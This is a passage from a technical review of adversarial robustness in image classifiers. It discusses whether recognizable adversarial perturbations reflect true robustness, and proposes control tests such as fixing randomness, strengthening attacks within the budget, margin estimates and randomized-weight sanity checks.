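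The rise in tolerance probably overstates the rise in robustness. The PGD attack took only three steps, so it may have missed smaller successful perturbations. The most accurate network also took images 336 pixels wide, where the same change to every pixel has 1.5 times the L2 length it has in images 224 pixels wide. Linsley and colleagues found that this network had about the same tolerance as the adversarially trained ones. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested two transformers of the same design with AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained one had a robust accuracy of 59.56%, while the undefended one had a robust accuracy of zero despite its 86.13% clean accuracy.

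The alignment results seem more reliable. Linsley and colleagues repeated the test on 100 networks with the slower but stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, and the alignment scores from the two attacks had a correlation of 0.87.

However, a ClickMe map records only where the important features are, not what a perturbation should look like. Static confined to a monkey's face would score well, and a recognizable dog drawn in the background would score badly. The study is therefore good evidence that attacks on more accurate networks rely less on the parts of an image that people use, but it doesn't show whether people would recognize anything in the perturbations.

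### Robust face classifiers

Smith and colleagues compared classifiers' gradients during their model-inversion attacks, which reconstruct faces from a classifier's training data. More robust classifiers generally had more recognizable gradients. The gradients of the two adversarially trained classifiers clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth. So did the gradients of a classifier trained with negative label smoothing, a privacy defense, even though its robust accuracy was only 6.8% at a perturbation budget of about 0.6/255.

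They also calculated an alignment score, which measures how much of the gradient the attack's image generator can follow. If g is the gradient and P keeps only the directions in which the generator can change the face, the score is

‖P g‖ / ‖g‖

The table compares this score with robust accuracy for 7 of the 13 ResNet-152 classifiers trained on the FaceScrub dataset. Trap-MID and RoLSS-SSF are privacy defenses, and MixUp trains a network on blends of two images.

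| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.13/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap-MID | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.011 |
| MixUp | 78.9% | 0.0% | 0.077 |
| Undefended | 85.3% | 0.0% | 0.144 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 72.1% | 0.0% | 0.192 |
| Negative label smoothing | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.216 |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.420 |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 87.7% | 12.8% | 0.393 |

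Of the 13 classifiers, the two adversarially trained ones had the highest alignment scores, and the three with no robust accuracy even at 0.13/255 had the lowest. Among the other eight, the rank correlation between alignment and robust accuracy at 0.13/255 was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few classifiers. The score also did not distinguish the two adversarially trained classifiers by their accuracy at 8/255.

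So alignment can separate very fragile networks from adversarially trained ones without ranking the networks in between by robustness. This may also be why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who compare undefended networks with strongly robust ones, conclude that one can identify a robust network simply by looking at its gradients.

### Different measures of alignment

Most of these comparisons rely on formulas or on the researchers' own visual judgment. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested other people instead in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and generated metamers, images that produce matching activity to a photograph in one layer of a network. People then sorted each image into one of 16 object categories.

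Feather and colleagues found that people did little better than chance at recognizing metamers from the last layers of ten standard vision networks. Some changes to a network's training or architecture made its metamers more recognizable without making the network more robust. This is direct human evidence that perceptual alignment can increase without robustness, although matching the activity of a whole layer is a different task from raising the score of one class. They also found that other networks' answers predicted people's answers well, which gives some support to the metamer study by Lukas and colleagues, which relied on networks' answers.

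The five comparisons differ at almost every step:

| Study | Starting image | End of the search | Measure of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | Photograph | No search, only one gradient | Similarity to a diffusion model's score |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Uniform noise | 0.9 confidence | Participation ratio, and recognizability by eye |
| Linsley and colleagues | Photograph | Smallest successful perturbation found | Overlap with the parts people marked |
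| Feather and colleagues | Noise | Matching activity in one layer | People's choice of category |
| Smith and colleagues | Generated face | 50 steps | Share of the gradient the generator can follow |

A network can do well on one measure of alignment and badly on another. For example, its gradient on a photo of a dog may trace the dog's edges and resemble the diffusion model's score, even if following the network's gradients from pure noise never produces a dog.

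### Why ensembles may not follow the trend

The clearest correlation between robustness and alignment, across 18 networks, comes almost entirely from adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training shrinks a network's gradient and removes much of its noise, so robustness and alignment rise together. Averaging several networks mostly removes noise, so the perturbations can keep getting clearer while robustness approaches a fixed limit.

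Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with gradient masking, because sampling from them would have taken much more computation. They therefore did not test the correlation on the defenses most likely to combine clear images with little robustness. The *Ensemble everything everywhere* defense would probably not have fit the trend on CIFAR-100, where its images were much clearer than those of a network about three times as robust.

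Even the participation ratio could be misleading for such a defense. Uniform noise has the same variance in all 3,072 directions, so its ratio is 3,072. If the attack adds 10% to the total variance, all of it in the 48 broad color patterns that a 4×4 image can contain, the ratio falls to about 2,000. A classifier that processes images at several resolutions steers the attack toward these patterns, so its samples could have a lower ratio than those of an equally robust ordinary network.

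Model-inversion research shows how badly such a trend can extrapolate. The formula that Smith and colleagues tested originally worked almost perfectly for the three kinds of privacy defense it was designed for, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952. For other defenses and training methods, the pseudo-R² was only 0.317, and refitting the formula with the same attack and scoring raised it only to 0.598.

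## Tests that separate robustness from averaging

A trend across many networks is weak evidence about one new classifier, especially an ensemble or a randomized model. When attacks on such a classifier look meaningful, a researcher can test it directly. The most useful tests are those where the three explanations predict different results.

| Test | If the model is robust | If averaging cleaned up the attack | If the attack changed what the image shows | Done so far |
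|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack one member, or fix the randomness | Still readable | Mostly static | No clear prediction | Pictures only for ordinary networks |
| Average as many perturbations from undefended networks | Static | About equally readable | No clear prediction | In part, never with matching numbers |
| Strengthen the attack at the same budget | Accuracy falls slightly | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy falls, and people's answers change too | Yes, on *Ensemble everything everywhere* |
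| View successful perturbations at a small budget | Few succeed, and most are readable | Many succeed, and they are static without averaging | Target class visible at normal contrast | Yes, on the same defense, by eye |
| Divide the margin by the gradient's size | Well above the budget | Below the budget | Close to the change that alters people's answers | Gradient sizes only |
| Ask people to classify the perturbed images | No clear prediction | Original object | Target class | On other networks, but only two images from this defense |
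| Repeat the attack on untrained networks | No recognizable object | Either result possible | No recognizable object | On single networks, not on averaged perturbations |

Each prediction assumes that only one explanation is true. Real results may be mixed.

### Taking the averaging away

To hold the randomness constant, the tester uses the same noise and shifts at every step of the attack. If they change between steps, an attack of a few hundred steps still averages over them. With an ensemble, the tester attacks one member at a time. If the pictures then turn to static, much of their clarity came from averaging.

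Averaging can make perturbations from ordinary networks recognizable. Menn and colleagues got static from a single ResNet-50 but visible sharks from the average of 2,700 perturbations. For *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Zhang and colleagues fixed the defense's random changes only to plot the loss, which became much smoother. They did not show perturbations computed with those changes fixed. Computing them that way would remove only part of the smoothing, because the defense's four resolutions would still spread the gradient into broad patches.

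Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. If a perturbation computed from only one noisy copy looked like static, that would show that averaging made the perturbation readable. It would not affect the robustness certificate, which covers only the averaged classifier.

### Giving an undefended network the same averaging

The opposite test keeps the averaging and removes the defense. The undefended network should get the same starting image, loss and budget, and the same number of noisy copies, steps and resolutions.

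In their smoothing experiment, Kaur and colleagues used 6,000 noisy gradients to make each picture from the smoothed classifier, but used a plain attack on the ordinary network. The experiment lacks two comparisons, an averaged attack on the ordinary network and a plain attack on the network trained with noise.

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) report the closest published result in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier version of the study of 270 networks. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each image and added up the perturbations from one ordinary network. At a noise level of 0.05, faint checkerboard patterns appeared. At 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Kaur and colleagues used, the patterns were clearer and had a different spacing. The patterns may come from the way convolutional networks process pixel grids.

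This shows that a pattern can remain after averaging over 1,000 copies without depicting anything. It doesn't settle what the averaged attack on Kaur and colleagues' ordinary network would produce, because it was not a large-budget attack toward a chosen class.

Averaging perturbations over 270 networks revealed objects, but a proper control needs as many networks as the ensemble being tested. An ensemble of ten, for example, should be compared with ten ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

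Attackers use the same averaging to fool models they can't inspect. For example, *SEGA* (2025) attacks models that rate image quality, using gradients averaged over several source models and several noisy copies of the image for each model.

A readable average can show that the perturbations share a readable part, but not that the model resists attack, because resistance depends on the smallest change that fools the model.

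### Strengthening the attack within the budget

This test measures robustness directly. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of *Ensemble everything everywhere* after each improvement to their attack, always with a final perturbation of at most 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a mean during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
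| Also averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more draws, other step counts and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

No single change accounts for the whole drop. If testing had stopped after the long PGD attack, the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would still have appeared to be 54%. By comparison, a better attack lowered one leading RobustBench entry by only about two points.

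One sign that an attack is strong enough is that extra computation stops improving it. In a test on 32 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement beyond 100 random draws per step. This shows only that more draws would not help that attack. A different loss or substitute model might still do better.

Holding the budget fixed also takes care. One version of the attack allows three times the budget for the first 30% of steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the normal budget for the rest. This is legitimate because only the final image has to stay within the budget. After the error in their first evaluation, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their PGD attack and evaluated them with a separate program.

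They also attacked images that the defense had already misclassified. A randomized model may classify such an image correctly on its next run, so skipping it could inflate robust accuracy.

### Small perturbations and the margin

A tester should also look at successful perturbations within the budget used to measure robustness. A random sample, magnified by the same amount for every model, is better evidence than a few striking examples, because only some of the perturbations Zhang and colleagues show are readable.

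People should judge these pictures, preferably without seeing the original photographs. Networks can be poor substitutes because they could score noise as a recognizable object. When Menn and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks 100 images of random noise, one network classified all of them as cats and another classified all of them as birds. Their test networks also classified perturbations as "cat" when the outlines were hard for people to identify.

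Dividing the classification margin (the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score) by the length of its gradient gives a quick estimate of the smallest L2 change that fools the model. For L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

For example, suppose the margin is 5. If the absolute values add up to 4,000, changing each color value by 0.00125, or about 0.3/255, should be enough to fool the model. If they add up to 40, the required change is 0.125, or about 32/255. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, note that most modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like a linear function within each small region of image space. The estimate is exact if the nearest error lies in the same region as the image.

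Comparing this ratio for the ensemble and for each member would show how much averaging helps. Averaging ten members should raise the ratio about threefold at most, so a much larger rise would need another explanation, such as gradient masking.

### Adding the same function to every score

Appearance can mislead even without averaging. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every class score can change the gradients of a classifier's scores arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

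Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. Let the cat score be 2x₁ and the dog score 2x₂, then add 10x₁ + 10x₂ to both.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| Dog score | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Gradient of the cat score | (2, 0) | (12, 10) |
| Gradient of the dog score | (0, 2) | (10, 12) |
| Gradient of the loss for "cat" | (−0.54, 0.54) | (−0.54, 0.54) |

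The cat and dog gradients were at right angles before the change and are almost parallel after it. On a full-size image, g could be a weighted sum of the pixels whose weights form a drawing of a teapot. With large enough weights, the gradient of every class score would look like a teapot, but the classifier would be exactly as robust as before.

The loss gradient stays the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If pⱼ is the probability of class j and fⱼ its score, the gradient of the loss for class i is

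∇ₓ Lᵢ = −∇ₓ fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓ fⱼ

Adding g to every score adds −∇g to the first term. It adds ∇g to the second term because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two additions cancel.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an altered VGG19 network. Heatmaps based on the network's raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture wherever the relevant object was, while those based on the probabilities after softmax did not change.

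Ordinary training doesn't determine the component that all the class scores share, so this component can be a problem even in the alignment experiments, where nobody tampered with the networks. Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of the target class's raw score because it produced better-looking pictures than the gradient of the loss. Some of the extra clarity could have come from the shared component, which has no effect on the smoothed classifier's decisions. Using the loss, or the difference between two class scores, avoids this problem.

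Srinivas and Fleuret also changed score gradients through training. They trained one CIFAR-100 network to match its score gradients to the directions in which images become more probable, and another to do roughly the opposite. The second network was slightly more accurate (74.87% versus 72.20%), but an independent network recognized the intended class in only 16.40% of the images generated from it, compared with 72.75% for the first. This is weaker evidence than the exact counterexample because the two networks make different predictions and Srinivas and Fleuret did not measure their adversarial robustness.

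Loss gradients can also be misleading. Adding a sine wave with a height of 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but a fast enough wave can change each gradient entry by 10. A similar ripple in the scores would make the margin estimate far too small. A single gradient can therefore be a poor guide to what happens over the whole budget, which is another reason to run a strong attack.

### The choice of regularizer

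The search for an image can also include a regularizer, which is an added term that favors some kinds of image over others. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much this choice matters. They generated metamers of a target image xₜ by starting from noise and minimizing

‖h(xₜ) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖h(xₜ)‖₂ + λ · R(x)

Here h(x) is the network's activity in an inner layer for the image x. They compared three versions of R, the first of which was zero. The second, "human-leaning" version favored smooth, natural-looking images and required them to survive small transformations. The third, "adversarial" version rewarded perceptual distance from the target. Alignment was the share of finished images that were closer to the target than to the starting noise, as measured by LPIPS.

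| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy | Alignment, no regularizer | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, adversarially trained | 52.86% | 82.75% | 86.25% | 1.33% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 50.92% | 63.25% | 79.00% | 0.33% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 51.02% | 23.25% | 64.75% | 3.00% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 48.36% | 0.25% | 41.41% | 1.00% |
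| DenseNet121, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 26.56% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.09% | 1.33% |

The four adversarially trained networks have similar robust accuracies, but without a regularizer their alignment ranges from near 0% to 83%. Comparing scores with and without a regularizer could even rank an ordinary network above a robust one. The ordinary ResNet18 scores 21% with the human-leaning regularizer, while the robust VGG16 scores 0.25% without one.

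LPIPS probably understated the VGG16's alignment with human perception. When Nanda and colleagues tested images made without a regularizer, people matched 38.8% of the VGG16's images to the target, compared with between 82% and 99% for the other three robust networks. The large difference between architectures therefore remains when people judge the images.

They recommend comparing models without a regularizer, because the human-leaning one overestimates alignment. That advice also applies to multi-resolution attacks, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe their multi-resolution method as an "interpretability prior". A tester who uses it should apply it to every model in the comparison.

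Searches using the adversarial regularizer found images that looked nothing like the target for nearly every network, including the robust ones. When a perturbation is readable, a harder test would be to search similarly for an unreadable one that fools the model within the same size limit.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A recognizable object in an untargeted perturbation may just be a copy of the photograph's edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows how an untrained network can produce such a copy.

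In a one-dimensional version of their example, a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and continues at the same levels on both sides. At each position, a filter multiplies the left neighbor by 2 and the right neighbor by −1, adds the two, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's score is the sum of all these outputs. In flat areas every output is positive, so each pixel's gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. Two outputs drop to zero at the jump in brightness, and the gradients for the eight pixels are

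1, 1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 1, 1

The edge stands out even though the filter's weights are arbitrary.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a control in which the researcher replaces a network's weights with random ones, from the last layer to the first, and checks whether the picture changes. On an ImageNet network, plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same picture regardless of the weights. With methods that multiply the gradient by the image, a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original picture.

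Nobody appears to have applied this control to averaged adversarial perturbations, and neither study by Menn and colleagues reports it. In the closest test, Elliott and colleagues used perturbations from a single VGG19 network. They had penalized changes to the network's inner layers so that the perturbations would concentrate on objects. As they randomized more layers, the perturbations spread to other objects and textured areas, then mostly disappeared. Elliott and colleagues tested three images and showed only the blurred magnitude of each perturbation.

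The control should be easy to run, since *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on 200 untrained networks, each at ten random points. It would also be worthwhile, because *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports successful visualizations from untrained networks and suggests that such images may reveal more about the architecture than about the training.

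To apply this test to the shark pictures, a researcher would give the 270 networks random weights, repeat the averaging and ask people to name the objects. The perturbation's sign along an edge should vary between networks with independent random weights, so averaging should weaken the outline. But recognition alone might not be decisive, because scaling the average for display amplifies whatever remains, and even a faint trace concentrated along the edges could look like a shark. The researcher should also report the average's length before scaling and whether it fools other networks.

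Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations fooled other networks. A copy of the edges with arbitrary signs would be unlikely to do that, so learned features probably contribute to the outlines. The objection is stronger for averaging over noisy copies of a single network, because the weights stay the same and edge patterns may not cancel.

A second control by Adebayo and colleagues trains networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled training labels and did no better than chance on test images. Both their plain gradients and SmoothGrad's averaged gradients differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Repeating the 270-network experiment with shuffled labels would show whether the outlines require learning the classes or only filters adapted to natural images.
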